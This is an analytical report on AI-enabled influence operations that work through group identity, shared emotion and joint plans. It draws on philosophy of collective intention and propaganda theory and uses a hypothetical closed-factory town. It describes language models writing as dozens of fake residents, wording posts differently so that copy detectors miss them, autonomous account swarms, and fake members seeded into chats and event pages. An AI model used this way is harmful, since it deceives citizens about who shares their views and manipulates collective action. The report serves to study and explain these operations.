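# AI influence operations that work through group identity and shared emotion

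## What is an influence operation, and what can it try to change?

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape what a population thinks, feels or does, usually by people who hide their involvement. Governments run such operations at home and abroad. *Online Influence Campaigns*, a survey by Musulan, Xia and colleagues (2025), also lists political parties, contractors who sell the service, volunteers with a cause, and people who only want the advertising revenue. Older tools include leaflets, radio broadcasts and planted newspaper stories. Much of the work now runs through social media accounts that pose as ordinary people.

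Officials and journalists usually describe the danger of influence operations as the spread of lies, and the remedy as correcting or removing them. Some researchers instead think these operations work mainly by influencing what groups feel, who people think they are and what they plan to do together, and that AI makes this easier. This view combines several claims that could be true or false separately, and loose vocabulary has made them harder to distinguish.

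### Terms

The Carnegie Endowment (2020), a think tank, objected that EU institutions used "disinformation" as a catch-all for both people who innocently pass on a mistake and hostile states running a campaign. It proposed four terms instead, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, also defined in its Democracy Action Plan of December 2020. Misinformation is false or misleading content that people share without meaning harm, such as a wrong rumour they send to their family. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive, or for economic or political gain. An information influence operation is a coordinated effort to influence an audience by a range of deceptive means. Foreign interference is a foreign state's attempt to use coercion or deception to disrupt how people freely form their political will.

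Misinformation and disinformation are the only ones of these terms that require false or misleading content. The Commission called outright false content "only one technique" and also listed fake profiles and false engagement, meaning likes, shares and comments that make a position look more popular than it is. OpenAI, which bans ChatGPT accounts used for influence operations, similarly defines covert influence operations in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) by deception about who is acting and what they intend.

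"Propaganda" is an older and broader term than "influence operation". It entered politics through the Vatican, which set up a congregation for propagating the faith in 1622. The textbook *Propaganda & Persuasion* (Jowett and O'Donnell, 2015) defines propaganda as a deliberate and systematic attempt to shape perceptions and direct behaviour towards a response that the propagandist wants. Under this definition, propaganda can be true and its source can be public. The book's example is *The Battle of Midway*, which the director John Ford made for the US Navy during the Second World War. Ford combined his footage of the real battle with scenes of an American family at home to strengthen support for the war. Jowett and O'Donnell count the film as propaganda although it was "neither deceitful nor false" and everyone knew its source. *Propaganda, Irrationality, and Group Agency*, by the philosopher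 Megan Hyska (2021), gives the example of managers who oppose a union and hand out pamphlets about workplaces that lost their jobs to outsourcing after a union drive. The pamphlets are propaganda even if every story in them is true and organising really is risky.

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a platform's term for accounts acting together while hiding who they are or their links to one another. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, which covers Facebook and Instagram, applies "agnostic of content or ideology", so a network that posts only accurate news can break it by lying about who runs the accounts. Older versions also forbade deceiving users about how popular something is. The late 2026 wording still covers deception about identity and origin but no longer lists popularity.

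The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, moved furthest from defining the problem as falsehood. *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2021) proposed replacing "disinformation" with the phrase in its title when foreign actors are involved, and described a pattern of behaviour that is manipulative, intentional, coordinated and mostly legal. It describes the harm as "a distorted impression of public opinion and of reality". The difference between these two distortions is important for what follows.

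*What Makes An Influence Operation Malign*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes three criteria for judging whether an operation is harmful: how open the operators are about their origin, the quality of the content, and what they call on people to do. Accuracy counts only as part of content quality, and concealment alone does not settle whether an operation is harmful.

### Four targets

*Military Information Support Operations*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff manual on what the armed forces used to call psychological operations, lists four things to influence: emotions, motives, objective reasoning and, ultimately, behaviour. A slightly different division is more useful for operations aimed at groups.

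An operation can try to change beliefs about events, people or policies, such as "officials rigged the vote". It can try to change emotions by making people angry, frightened, proud or ashamed, or by keeping alive a feeling that would otherwise fade. It can also try to change group identity, the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group. The operator might remind people of a membership they seldom think about, change who counts as a member, or make the division between members and outsiders feel more hostile. Finally, an operation can try to change people's joint plans to march, boycott, vote or stay at home. Philosophers disagree about what makes an intention shared, but for this report it is enough that most people join such plans only if they expect others to.

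A belief about the group is a belief about what others in one's group think, feel or will do, such as "We are all furious." It differs from other beliefs about the world in two ways. First, people seldom check it against a record. They judge by the voices they happen to hear, and an operator can supply some of those voices. Second, it can come true because people hold it. Someone who thinks the neighbours are furious may find it easier to be furious too, whereas believing that officials rigged a vote cannot make it true. When fake accounts give the false impression that many independent people agree, they create synthetic consensus, which is a false belief about the group.

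### A closed factory

Suppose the largest employer in a town of 20,000, a furniture factory, has closed. The council must decide whether to sell the site to a warehouse company or wait for a buyer who would restart production. An operator in another country has no stake in the factory but wants to turn the town against its council, so it runs forty accounts that pose as residents.

| Target | Sample message | Could a fact-checker rate it? |
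|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the world | "The council had a rescue offer in March and turned it down." | Yes. The minutes and the supposed bidder can settle it. |
| Emotions | "Drove past the gates today and had to pull over. Thirty-one years, and they left the Christmas lights up." | Barely. The lights are checkable and beside the point. |
| Group identity | "You can always tell the factory families from the people who moved here for the view." | No. It is an opinion about who belongs. |
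| Joint plans | "Saturday, ten o'clock, at the gates. Wear your old work jacket." | No. It is an invitation. |
| Beliefs about the group, which feed the other targets | "Nobody on our street believes a word the council says any more." | Only with a survey of the street. |

Meta's rules for the outside organisations that check facts on its platforms give roughly these answers. Under Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* policy opinion is not eligible for a rating, though opinion that rests on false information may be. If the post about the Christmas lights went on to blame the council for refusing the rescue, a checker could rate it on that ground. The operator's obvious move is to leave the sentence out. (In the United States the question no longer arises in this form, because Meta has ended its fact-checking partnerships there, a step it announced in January 2025, as Platformer reported in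 *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*.)

The first message might also be true. If the council did refuse an offer, a fact-checker would confirm it and the operator would keep posting it. In the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, Catherine Theohary notes that factual information can serve strategic goals, sometimes better than deception.

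The number of accounts is the harder problem. Suppose forty accounts posing as neighbours each write that they are upset. No single post makes a false statement about the council or the factory, but a resident who reads them all concludes that the town is angry, which may be false. A fact-checker who reviews one post at a time will miss this. The conclusion may also become true, because real residents who had kept quiet may speak up once they think others agree with them. If enough of them do, "we are all furious" becomes a fair description of the town.

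Operators do attach themselves to disputes of this kind. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI described a set of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that produced comments and images blaming new data centres for rising household electricity bills. The operators were exploiting an existing worry. OpenAI found no sign that the material spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own accounts. OpenAI depends on data centres and so has an interest in the subject, but the finding of little reach does little to serve that interest.

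### Three readings of the claim

When people say that influence operations are not really about false information, they may mean any of three things.

On the content reading, most of the messages are not false. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Nathaniel Gleicher (2019), then head of cybersecurity policy at Facebook, said that most of what coordinated campaigns share "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political talk if it came from authentic users. Facebook had removed more than fifty networks in the previous year, so Gleicher had wide experience to draw on, but he gave no count and was defending a policy of judging accounts by behaviour. "Not provably false" is also a weak standard, which jokes, insults and expressions of grief all meet. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (Scala, 2026) describes material that is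 neither plainly true nor plainly false, such as authentic documents taken out of context, selective facts, and minor errors blown up into scandals. Such messages are misleading, and the usual definition of disinformation includes misleading content. If "misleading" is defined broadly enough, nearly every operation counts as disinformation and the content reading is false by definition. The content reading is therefore substantial only in a narrower form, that a fact-checker who looked at the messages one at a time would not mark most of them false.

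On the mechanism reading, a message changes people more by stirring an emotion or touching their sense of who they are than through the information in it. Ganaele Langlois and Rory Sharp (2026) argue in *Affect, Certainty, and Mis/Disinformation* that feeling guides people before they reason consciously, so fact-checking misses the process by which emotional reactions turn into personal and collective certainties. Calum Matheson (2025), in *Scholars Must Recognize the Role of Affect and Emotion in Disinformation*, is more moderate and calls help with information and logic necessary but not sufficient. Both arguments are theoretical. To test them, a researcher would have to vary the feeling in a message while holding the facts constant, or the reverse, and see whether it still changes people. Separating the two is difficult because emotions usually rest on beliefs. If residents are angry at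 the council because of something they think it did, evidence that angry people turned up on Saturday does not show whether the anger or the belief brought them.

On the effect reading, an influence operation produces action and may leave people's opinions unchanged. Bruce Lannes Smith and Harold Lasswell described propaganda in terms of action in 1946, as a means by which large numbers of people "are induced to act together" (quoted in the Media Education Lab's *What is Propaganda?*). Jacques Ellul, the French theorist of propaganda, thought it a mistake to look for changed ideas. In a line that Hyska quotes, he wrote that modern propaganda aims "no longer to modify ideas, but to provoke action". His 1965 definition, given in the University of Illinois' *What is Propaganda?*, also counts passive participation, so an operation that persuades people to stay at home could qualify. But Ellul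 and the military planners are describing what operations aim to do, which may differ from what they achieve. To show that the effect reading is right about a given operation, researchers need evidence that people acted, that they would not have acted without the operation, and that their opinions had not changed first.

The readings can lead to different conclusions about the factory town. If residents learn from an accurate post that the council refused an offer, change their minds and vote the councillors out, the content reading fits and the mechanism reading does not. A false rumour that the warehouse will bring in criminals could draw a crowd to the gates by frightening people, so a message can be false and still work through emotion. A month of posts about Christmas lights might leave the whole town sadder without prompting anyone to act.

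### What "AI-enabled" covers

The term "AI influence operation" covers four uses of AI, not all of them by the operator. The simplest is generating text and images. Scala points out that a language model can write many versions of a message with the same meaning but different wording, which defeats detectors that look for copied text. In the factory town example, one person could use a model to write as all forty residents, giving each a different street and grudge.

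Meier (2023), a researcher at the Swiss defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus, predicted in *Social Media Influence Operations* that models trained on conversation would let fake accounts reply to comments as well as post. A resident who doubts the story about the rescue offer can then get a patient reply from an account that appears to belong to a former colleague. AI swarms go further. They are autonomous groups of accounts that keep lasting identities and coordinate and adapt with little human direction.

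The fourth use is the ranking of feeds, in which software run by the platform chooses what each user sees and operators exploit it. The Commission warned in 2020 that coordinated fake accounts can manipulate ranking and recommendation. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, describes operators who track which posts do well and adjust their output to exploit the recommendation system. Ranking can also distort beliefs about the group with no operator involved. If a feed favours residents' angriest posts, readers will think the town is angrier than it is, even if every post is sincere and every account is genuine.

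## How can a group share an intention or an emotion?

A resident who reads a feed full of angry posts may decide alone to go to the factory gates on Saturday. A hundred neighbours may each do the same. They will form a crowd, but they have not planned anything together, and if the road floods on Friday night, each will reconsider alone. Philosophers who study collective intentionality, the capacity of several people to intend, believe or feel something together, have argued for some forty years about what such a crowd lacks.

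The best-known illustration comes from the philosopher John Searle's 1990 essay *Collective Intentions and Actions*. People sitting around a park all run to a shelter in the middle when it starts to rain, each wanting only to stay dry. On another day, the same people run to the same spot as dancers in an outdoor ballet. An onlooker might see no difference. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, concludes that the difference must lie in the runners' intentions, and perhaps in their other attitudes, because everything else is the same.

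A shared intention seems to be more than a set of individual intentions, even when people know about each other's. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013), two people each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow and each knows that the other does, but they may still be going separately. Similarly, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes two people who both intend to paint the same house, and know this, but could do the work while avoiding each other. Yet only individuals have minds, and few philosophers want to explain shared intention by adding a group mind.

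### Four accounts of shared intention

Searle thinks people have a special kind of intention, the we-intention, which they would express as "we intend". He calls it primitive, meaning that no collection of "I intend" states adds up to it, even with beliefs about what the others intend. Each person's contribution derives from the we-intention, so a football player blocks an opponent as part of the team's pass play. Searle rejected the idea of group minds as "a perfectly dreadful metaphysical excrescence" (quoted in Schmid (2009), *Overcoming the 'Cartesian Brainwash'*) and placed the we-intention inside each individual's head. He also held that what people intend cannot depend on whether they are right about their surroundings, so he accepted that one person could have a we-intention with nobody else there. He wrote that he could have all his intentions if the other people were an illusion,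 "even if I am a brain in a vat", meaning a brain that someone keeps alive and feeds with artificial experiences.

The obvious objection is that isolated we-intentions do not coordinate anything. If no dancer knew that the others had we-intentions, their arrival at the same spot would be as much a coincidence as the dash out of the rain. Searle later partly conceded the point. According to Chant, Hindriks and Preyer, in *Beyond the Big Four and the Big Five*, his 2010 account also requires each person to have beliefs about what the other participants intend to do.

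Michael Bratman builds shared intentions out of ordinary individual ones. On his account two people intend to do something together if and only if three conditions hold:

1. Each of them intends that they do it together.
2. Each intends that it come about because of both their intentions, and by way of detailed plans ("subplans") that mesh.
3. Both of these facts are common knowledge between them.

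Ruth and Martin, for example, are two former workers at the closed factory who plan to join Saturday's march. If each intends only to march, they may just end up in the same crowd. To meet condition 1, each has to intend that the two of them march. Condition 2 would not be met if Martin got Ruth to the gates by promising her a lift to the shops, because her intention to march would have played no part in getting her there. Condition 2 also requires the details of their plans to mesh. If Ruth wants to leave at nine and Martin wants to go by bus, a nine o'clock bus satisfies both. But if Ruth will only walk with the union, Martin will only walk with his church, and neither will compromise, they do not yet share an intention to march together, even if both would like to.

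Condition 3 requires common knowledge, which means that both people know, both know that both know, and so on without end. Suppose Ruth puts a note under Martin's door to say that she will be at the bus stop. Martin reads it and decides to go. Both now intend that they march, but Ruth does not know that he has seen the note, and she may not set out. Martin texts "see you there", but his phone dies before he can tell whether she has read it, so he doesn't know whether she is still unsure. Each further message settles one level of the series but leaves the next one open. Searle objected to basing shared intention on common knowledge because "my poor brain will not carry that many beliefs". The usual reply is that people need only be able to work out any given level if asked, and talking openly makes this easy. If Ruth and Martin agree face to face in the shop, each sees the other hear it, so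 neither is left in doubt.

*Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* lists two further conditions from the later version of the theory. Each person's intention must persist partly because the other's does, so if Ruth drops out, Martin's intention to march *with her* lapses too. The two must also respond to each other as they march.

Annette Baier, Frederick Stoutland and David Velleman objected to Bratman's account on the grounds that people can intend only what is up to them, and whether *they* march is not up to Ruth, because Martin has a say. Bratman answered that Ruth may have the intention if she can reliably predict that Martin will come to share it. His answer makes a shared plan depend on evidence about someone else's mind, and fake accounts manufacture that kind of evidence. Another criticism is that the account is circular. Schmid argues that once two people have a plan to meet for lunch,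 neither needs a further intention "that we have lunch". Each just intends to phone the other before noon to fix a place. The individual intentions from which Bratman builds a shared intention would then already presuppose one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Schmid co-wrote, expresses doubt that Bratman's reply, which appeals to the two people's mutual responsiveness, solves the problem. The entry is therefore not neutral, but the criticism is common.

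*Shared intention and personal intentions* (Gilbert, 2009) argues that people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body", which means acting together, as far as they can, like a single person who intends it. They form this commitment when each openly expresses readiness to enter into it with the others, in conditions of common knowledge. Staying silent can be enough to express readiness. Each person then owes the others their part and may rebuke anyone who fails to do theirs, and no one can cancel the commitment alone. For example, if Ruth and Martin are on a march together and Martin leaves halfway for a café without a word, Ruth can call after him, "Where are you going? We're marching." She would have no standing to say this to a stranger who happened to be walking beside her.

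Bratman agrees that people who plan together usually end up owing each other something, but he treats this as a normal result of sharing an intention, not as part of what sharing is. Schmid gives an example that supports Bratman. Two friends are in the habit of visiting a museum together on Sundays, on the understanding that either may stay away or wander off without explanation. Neither feels wronged when the other doesn't come, but when both do, it still seems right to say that they are visiting the museum together. Gilbert can reply that the obligations she means are not moral ones, and she accepts that they bind even people who join under coercion. Her view also has a strange consequence for large groups, because if only the whole group can dissolve a commitment, one marcher who refuses could in principle hold thousands of others to it.

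The Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela asks in what capacity people act. With Kaarlo Miller he analysed a person's we-intention as an intention to do one's own part, a belief that the others will do theirs, and a belief that the participants mutually believe the joint action is possible. Later he distinguished two modes of having an attitude. Ruth marches in the I-mode if she goes as a private person who would like the factory to reopen and enjoys the company, and in the we-mode if she goes as one of the factory families, because this is what the families are doing. Hakli and Mäkelä explain in *Planning in the We-mode* (2017) that people in the we-mode take the group's beliefs and intentions as premises and work out their own part from there, almost as if they were limbs of a larger agent. Tuomela thinks that only individuals have minds in the full sense and that members construct their group's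 attitudes. These constructed attitudes still have real effects, because people who see themselves as a group behave differently from people who do not.

Tuomela's account connects most directly to group identity, and the we-intention it describes includes two beliefs about the group. Persuading Ruth that the others are going might be enough to give her a we-intention, even if her opinion of the council stays the same.

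We may need more than one of these theories. Butterfill (2025) argues that different accounts of shared intention are needed to explain different things. That seems right for protests, where two friends on a bus and ten thousand strangers in a square may be acting together in different senses.

### Shared emotion and caught emotion

A collective emotion is one that people feel as members of a group and know to be common among them. Thousands of people in the town may be angry about the closure without sharing their anger in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, collective emotions give people a shared sense of what matters to them and make them ready to act jointly. An operator who wants a crowd might therefore start by trying to evoke one.

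The German phenomenologist Gerda Walther held in 1923 that two people share an experience when both have it, each empathises with the other's, each identifies with the other's, and each is aware that the other identifies with theirs. These conditions are not enough, because one person might not realise that the other is aware of the identification, and then it is doubtful that they share anything. Adding a further condition raises the same problem again, which leads back to the endless series of common knowledge. Max Scheler, another German phenomenologist, thought that sharing a feeling did not require such mutual awareness. He gave the example of two parents at the deathbed of their child, who share one grief without thinking about each other at all. He described the national enthusiasm in Germany at the outbreak of the First World War in a similar way, and with disturbing approval. But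 it is hard to believe that people who share a feeling do not represent each other in *any* way.

Among current theorists, Gilbert extends joint commitment to emotions, so that people can be jointly committed to being angry, or to grieving, as a body. A marcher who joked at the gates would then be letting the others down, and they could tell him so. But in Gilbert's account of group belief, the members need not personally hold the belief. If the same goes for emotion, a group could be angry while no one in it felt angry, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Schmid takes up Scheler's idea and argues that people can share the feeling itself, so that they have in some sense one feeling rather than several similar ones.

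Mikko Salmela and Christian von Scheve explain collective emotions through concerns, the things people care about and to which their emotions respond. In their view, people have a collective emotion when a shared concern makes them see an event in the same light, and the emotion is more strongly collective the more the concern belongs to them as a group. After a factory closes, former workers who each worry about their own pension have concerns that merely overlap. If they are angry about what the closure has done to "the factory families", they care as members of the group, in something like Tuomela's we-mode. This approach has the advantage of allowing for degrees, and it also explains why appealing to a group's grievance can make many private worries more political without telling anyone a new fact.

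Emotional contagion differs from collective emotion. People pick up moods from one another's faces, voices and posture, often without noticing, as when one crying baby sets off a whole nursery. The babies have no thought of a "we" and need not all be crying about the same thing, or about anything. Adults caught up in a crowd's mood can be in much the same position. The sociologist Émile Durkheim described people gripped by a mass emotion that they could not make sense of through their own views and feelings. Contagion can turn into collective emotion if people come to regard the feeling as theirs and find something for it to be about. But contagion alone could explain a study's finding that angry posts make readers angrier. To show collective emotion, researchers would also need evidence that the readers felt angry as members of some group and believed the other members did too.

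### One real person in the chat

Suppose Ruth joins a chat called "Gates Saturday", where an operator abroad runs the other eleven accounts with a language model. The operator uses them to send her messages that reminisce about the canteen, ask about her bad knee, and promise that everyone will be there. Ruth buys a thermos and tells her sister, "We're going on Saturday." Is that true when the other members are fake accounts?

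On Searle's view, Ruth has a real we-intention. Everything he requires is in her head, including the beliefs about other participants that he added later, because she only has to hold those beliefs and they need not be true. But she wrongly presupposes that her intention is collective, and Searle says of the general case that a person "may be mistaken" about this. He admitted that this is a peculiar kind of mistake, because people do not expect to be wrong about their own intentions, but he thought people were wrong about their own minds in other ways too.

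None of Bratman's three conditions is fully met. Condition 1 is only half met, because Ruth intends that they march and nobody else does. Condition 2 fails because there is no second intention for Ruth's to work through and no other plans for hers to mesh with. Condition 3 fails because it requires common knowledge that the first two hold, and no one can know something false. Ruth has an ordinary intention of her own that she and these people march together, and it rests on a mistaken prediction. Whether a language model could have intentions at all is a separate question, but none of these accounts intends to join the march on Saturday morning.

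On Gilbert's view, Ruth has no joint commitment with her eleven friends, because it takes the wills of two or more people to create one and the friends do not exist. The case is a little less clear if a human operator types the messages, because a real person has then, in a sense, expressed readiness to be jointly committed. Gilbert thinks coercion does not cancel a joint commitment, so someone might argue that lying does not cancel the liar's side of it. Even so, Ruth would be bound to one stranger overseas and not to the neighbours she has in mind. Anthonie Meijers, who defends a view close to Gilbert's, makes the general point that agreeing differs from seeming to agree, and that someone in Ruth's position cannot tell from what is in her own head which she has done.

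Tuomela's answer has changed. Schmid reports that in 1991 Tuomela, like Searle, thought a person could have a we-intention even if the other agents did not exist. By 2005 he had adopted a "collectivity condition", under which a participant has a we-intention only if the others have a matching one, so Ruth would not have one. Under both versions, the chat contains no *joint* intention, because that requires several people who each have a we-intention and believe that the others do too.

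Schmid uses his own version of the case to challenge Searle. Ann and Beth are looking at a Matisse together in a museum. An evil scientist puts Ann's brain in a vat and gives it the experience of still looking at the picture with Beth, who has run off to get help. Ann no longer shares an intention with Beth, even if she believes she does. A defender of Searle might say that this is only because Beth now intends something different. So the scientist catches Beth too and puts her brain in a second vat, where she has the same illusion about Ann. Their intentions match again, but Schmid denies that they are sharing one, because the match is an accident of two separate deceptions and sharing requires some real relation between the people.

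An operator could actually run a version of this. Ruth is in one chat with eleven fake members, and Martin is in another with eleven different ones. Both turn up at ten o'clock in old work jackets, looking for friends who are not there. Their intentions fit together perfectly, but they share nothing until they start talking to each other at the gates. If Ruth and Martin were instead in the same chat with ten fake members, they might answer each other, agree on the nine o'clock bus and each see that the other had read the plan. It would then be hard to deny that they share an intention, although both are badly wrong about how many others are in it. Schmid grants that a good deal of delusion is compatible with sharing.

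The same distinctions apply to Ruth's anger. She and the accounts have no joint commitment to be angry, and they can't share a single feeling or a set of concerns, because the accounts have no feelings or concerns. Her anger may still be collective in a weaker sense if real neighbours outside the chat care about the same things and she knows it. Any mood she has picked up from the messages is as real as one picked up from a friend, because contagion needs only the signs of a feeling, not a person who has it.

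### How Ruth has been wronged

Even if everything the accounts told Ruth about the council was accurate, they deceived her about themselves, and so about what she was part of. When she says "we", she is wrong about her own situation as well as about other people.

How bad that is depends partly on which theory is right. If Bratman is right, Ruth has relied on fabricated evidence about other people's minds. He also thinks one job of a shared intention is to give people a framework for bargaining over the details, but Ruth had no one to bargain with when she gave up the afternoon she had planned with her sister because "everyone else" could only do the morning. If Gilbert is right, she has also been misled about what she owes. She may get on the bus with a bad knee because she told them she would come. She wrongly thinks that she can count on them in return and complain if they let her down.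 Misleading her in this way is a wrong of its own, even if she would have gone to the march anyway, just as a forged contract wrongs someone who would have signed a real one.

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished intending that others do something from intending *with* them. A person can do the first simply by planning to influence others, and in that sense, he wrote, people are as open to influence as "sticks or stones". He thought that a person with only this sort of plan did not really intend with the others, because the plan was still entirely from the planner's own point of view. The operator intends that Ruth march but does not intend to march with her, while Ruth believes she is acting with people who regard her as one of them.

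Stephan and Walter (2025), in *Mind invasion*, use a wider term for this sort of harm. "Mind invasion", which they take from Jan Slaby, covers cases in which others arrange a person's surroundings so that the person's feelings change in a harmful way. One of their examples is *Gas Light*, the play in which a husband hides a brooch and moves a painting so that his wife will doubt her own memory. Ruth's chat is milder, and she might enjoy it. But Stephan and Walter point out that people do not always recognise the harm when someone is shaping their own minds, and that the harm can fall on others, such as the residents who have to live with whatever happens at the gates. Their definition requires harm, though, and people can disagree about whether there was any. A neighbour who wants the factory back may think the chat did Ruth good. The complaint that someone faked her companions does not depend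 on whether the chat harmed her.

### What an outsider can supply or forge

The four theories disagree about what a shared intention is, but they rely on much the same elements, and an outsider can influence all of them. (Hyska bases a theory of propaganda on this kind of thinking about groups.) For each element, it matters whether the operator supplies a real one or an imitation.

A common plan is the easiest part of a shared intention for an operator to provide. "Saturday, ten o'clock, at the gates" works equally well whoever wrote it, so the operator doesn't need to forge anything. In an example from Gilbert, Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together. They exchange pleased looks and start working out the details. They now share an intention to go, although they never made an agreement and Isobel, who had the idea, is not going. They would still share it if Isobel had bad motives.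 An operator who writes a plan and leaves real people to take it up can therefore cause a genuine shared intention.

Most of what these operations fake is the other people a target sees taking part. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood, an early influence on this literature, said that people engaged in a joint enterprise must know that they have partners but need not know exactly who the partners are. This is true of marches, and it allows for partners who do not exist. Gilbert similarly allows people to share an intention as members of a general category, such as people from factory families, rather than as named individuals. Threshold models assign each person their own number of others they need to see before joining in.

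An operator can fake expressions of readiness by having its accounts write "I'm in", but drawing real readiness out of real people may work better. Tuomela's *We-intentions revisited* (2005) describes the Bulletin Board View, on which people can form a joint intention without making an agreement with each other. Roughly, somebody posts a notice where everyone concerned can read it, and those who sign up can see who else has signed. An online event page works the same way. If an operator seeds the page with thirty invented names and thirty real residents then add theirs, the residents have truthfully told one another that they are ready to take part. On Gilbert's view, people who respond to the fakes may also come to owe something to each other, which makes leaving harder than if they had only read a post and felt angry.

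Common knowledge is the hardest to forge because, like all knowledge, it has to be true. The operator can produce only a false belief that everyone knows, and a single phone call to one of the supposed members could destroy it. Among real people, however, an operator can help create common knowledge, often just by choosing the right channel. If the operator sends "be at the gates" to fifty residents privately, each has to guess about the other forty-nine. If the operator posts it in a group where members can see who belongs and who has read each message, they have much less to guess. The residents who then come on Saturday will see each other there. If a platform exposes the fake accounts on Sunday, the residents will learn that they were fewer than they thought, but they will still know who came.

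## Does propaganda work by changing beliefs or by forming groups?

An operator that gets residents to march to the factory gates may have changed what they believe about the council. It may also have turned scattered residents into a group that can march. Philosophers disagree about which of these changes is characteristic of propaganda. The dispute is partly about how to define the word, but it also affects where people look for problems. People who see propaganda as a defect in messages will inspect the messages, and they may find nothing wrong with one that gives only a time and place, such as "Saturday, ten o'clock, at the gates".

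### The belief account

On the more common view, propaganda makes individuals believe things for bad reasons. Randal Marlin defines it as an organised attempt to influence a large audience in ways that bypass people's informed, rational judgement. For Sheryl Tuttle Ross, it is an "epistemically defective message" used to persuade a socially significant group on behalf of a political cause. A message can be defective because it is false or misleading, or because it relies on unsupported connections. Jason Stanley's *How Propaganda Works* (2015) pays more attention to what the audience already thinks, arguing that propaganda exploits flawed ideologies, which people keep despite the evidence because giving them up would mean losing too much. To accept that slavery was unjust, the children of a slave-owning family would have had to regard their own parents as evil and give up the luxuries they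 grew up with, so they formed beliefs that kept them from questioning it.

Wimberly, in *Propaganda*, traces these definitions to a shared concern about democracy. Many theorists value democratic decisions because they tend to be right, and some support this with Condorcet's jury theorem. In its simplest form, the theorem states that if each voter independently has a better than even chance of choosing the right answer, a majority has a better chance still. Three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time will reach a correct majority decision about 65 per cent of the time, and that probability approaches 100 per cent as the number of voters grows. If propaganda pushes each voter's chance below one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

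On the belief account, propaganda can be true. One of Stanley's examples is an Islamophobic politician who says that there are Muslims among us. The statement is true, but it frightens only listeners who already hold the false belief that Muslims are unusually violent. *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Fard, 2025) applies a belief account to AI-generated content and defines propaganda as the intentional manipulation of beliefs for political ends. It also allows for true propaganda. A news site that reports offences by white people as "crime" and offences by Black people as "Black crime" may get every fact right and still direct readers' attention where it wants. In later slides, Alfano, Klincewicz and Fard widened the definition to "beliefs and other attitudes", which is a large concession because attitudes include anger and loyalty.

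### Hyska's counterexamples

Teachers and weather forecasters also change beliefs, so an account of propaganda as belief change needs a way to identify which changes count. The usual answer is those that produce false or irrational beliefs, but Hyska describes cases of propaganda that need not produce either. In the simplest, workers read true stories about lost jobs in the anti-union pamphlet and reasonably conclude from this evidence that organising is risky. Unlike the politician's audience, they do not have to supply a falsehood themselves.

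Some governments put out messages that hardly anyone believes. In Hafiz al-Assad's Syria, official sources called the president the country's "premier pharmacist" and credited him with 99.2 per cent of the vote. Lisa Wedeen reported in her ethnography of Syrian political life that neither the people who organised this praise nor their audience believed it. Haifeng Huang calls such material "hard propaganda" and thinks it works as a display of strength. Many Chinese viewers dislike and mock the state's main television news, but they can see that a government must be powerful to broadcast it nationwide every evening at seven. They can also see that everyone else knows this and that hardly anyone objects in public. Huang found that Chinese college students who knew the government's messages better were no more satisfied with the government, but thought it more capable of keeping order and were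 less willing to express dissent. This is a correlation, and students who already feared the state may have paid more attention to its messages. If Huang's interpretation is right, though, the students had good evidence for concluding that the state was strong.

Hyska (2023), in *Against Irrationalism in the Theory of Propaganda*, asks why a state would broadcast absurd official praise if any absurdity, such as the claim that snow is purple, would show its power equally well. Following Wedeen, Hyska answers that the praise also gives officials a script they can make people recite. An officer visiting a Syrian regiment once ordered the soldiers to recount their dreams of the night before. One said that he had seen the leader's image in the sky and that the men had climbed ladders of fire to kiss it. It hardly mattered whether anyone had dreamed this, because each soldier learned that he would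 say such things under orders and saw that the others would too. Hyska grants that people who go through this may become unable to justify themselves to themselves, which some philosophers would call a kind of irrationality, but the television viewers do not have to recite anything.

Nineteenth-century anarchists had a way of persuading people by evidence, which they called propaganda by the deed. One example Paul Brousse gave in 1877 was a demonstration in Berne where police attacked protesters for displaying a red flag, though the phrase now suggests bombs and assassinations. The attack showed Swiss workers who had thought themselves free that they were not. Brousse believed that people who came home exhausted after eleven or twelve hours of work would learn more from this than from socialist pamphlets. Hyska compares the difference to that between claiming to speak Urdu and speaking it,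 since people who hear the Urdu don't have to take the speaker's word for it.

Defenders of the belief account can reply by widening the idea of a defective message. In *The Defectiveness of Propaganda*, Bonard, Contesi and Marques argue that Ross's definition should cover what an audience will naturally infer as well as what the words say. If a national broadcaster reports a battle with light losses and leaves out one with heavy losses, every sentence may be true, but viewers will assume that they have heard everything important. The union pamphlet may mislead in the same way if it leaves out the drives that succeeded. Hyska could answer that the pamphlet would still be propaganda even if hardly any had succeeded. The two sides are mostly using the word differently. Bonard and colleagues want to explain the usual current English sense, in which propaganda is always bad. Hyska points out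 that leftists have long called their own leaflets propaganda, doubts that any one concept is the authoritative one, and asks which would be most useful for thinking about politics, which happens between people, whereas a person can be irrational alone and about anything.

### Making and breaking groups

Hyska's own proposal comes from Hannah Arendt's *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). Arendt wrote that the true goal of totalitarian propaganda was "not persuasion, but organization of the polity". In her account, movements used propaganda to draw in outsiders and indoctrination on people who had already joined. Hyska extends the idea beyond totalitarian movements and adds that propaganda can also break groups up or stop them from forming. Hyska argues that propaganda characteristically creates or destroys group agency, the capacity of people to act as a group. For example, managers who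 hand out the pamphlets want to prevent a union, and the anarchists wanted to encourage an uprising.

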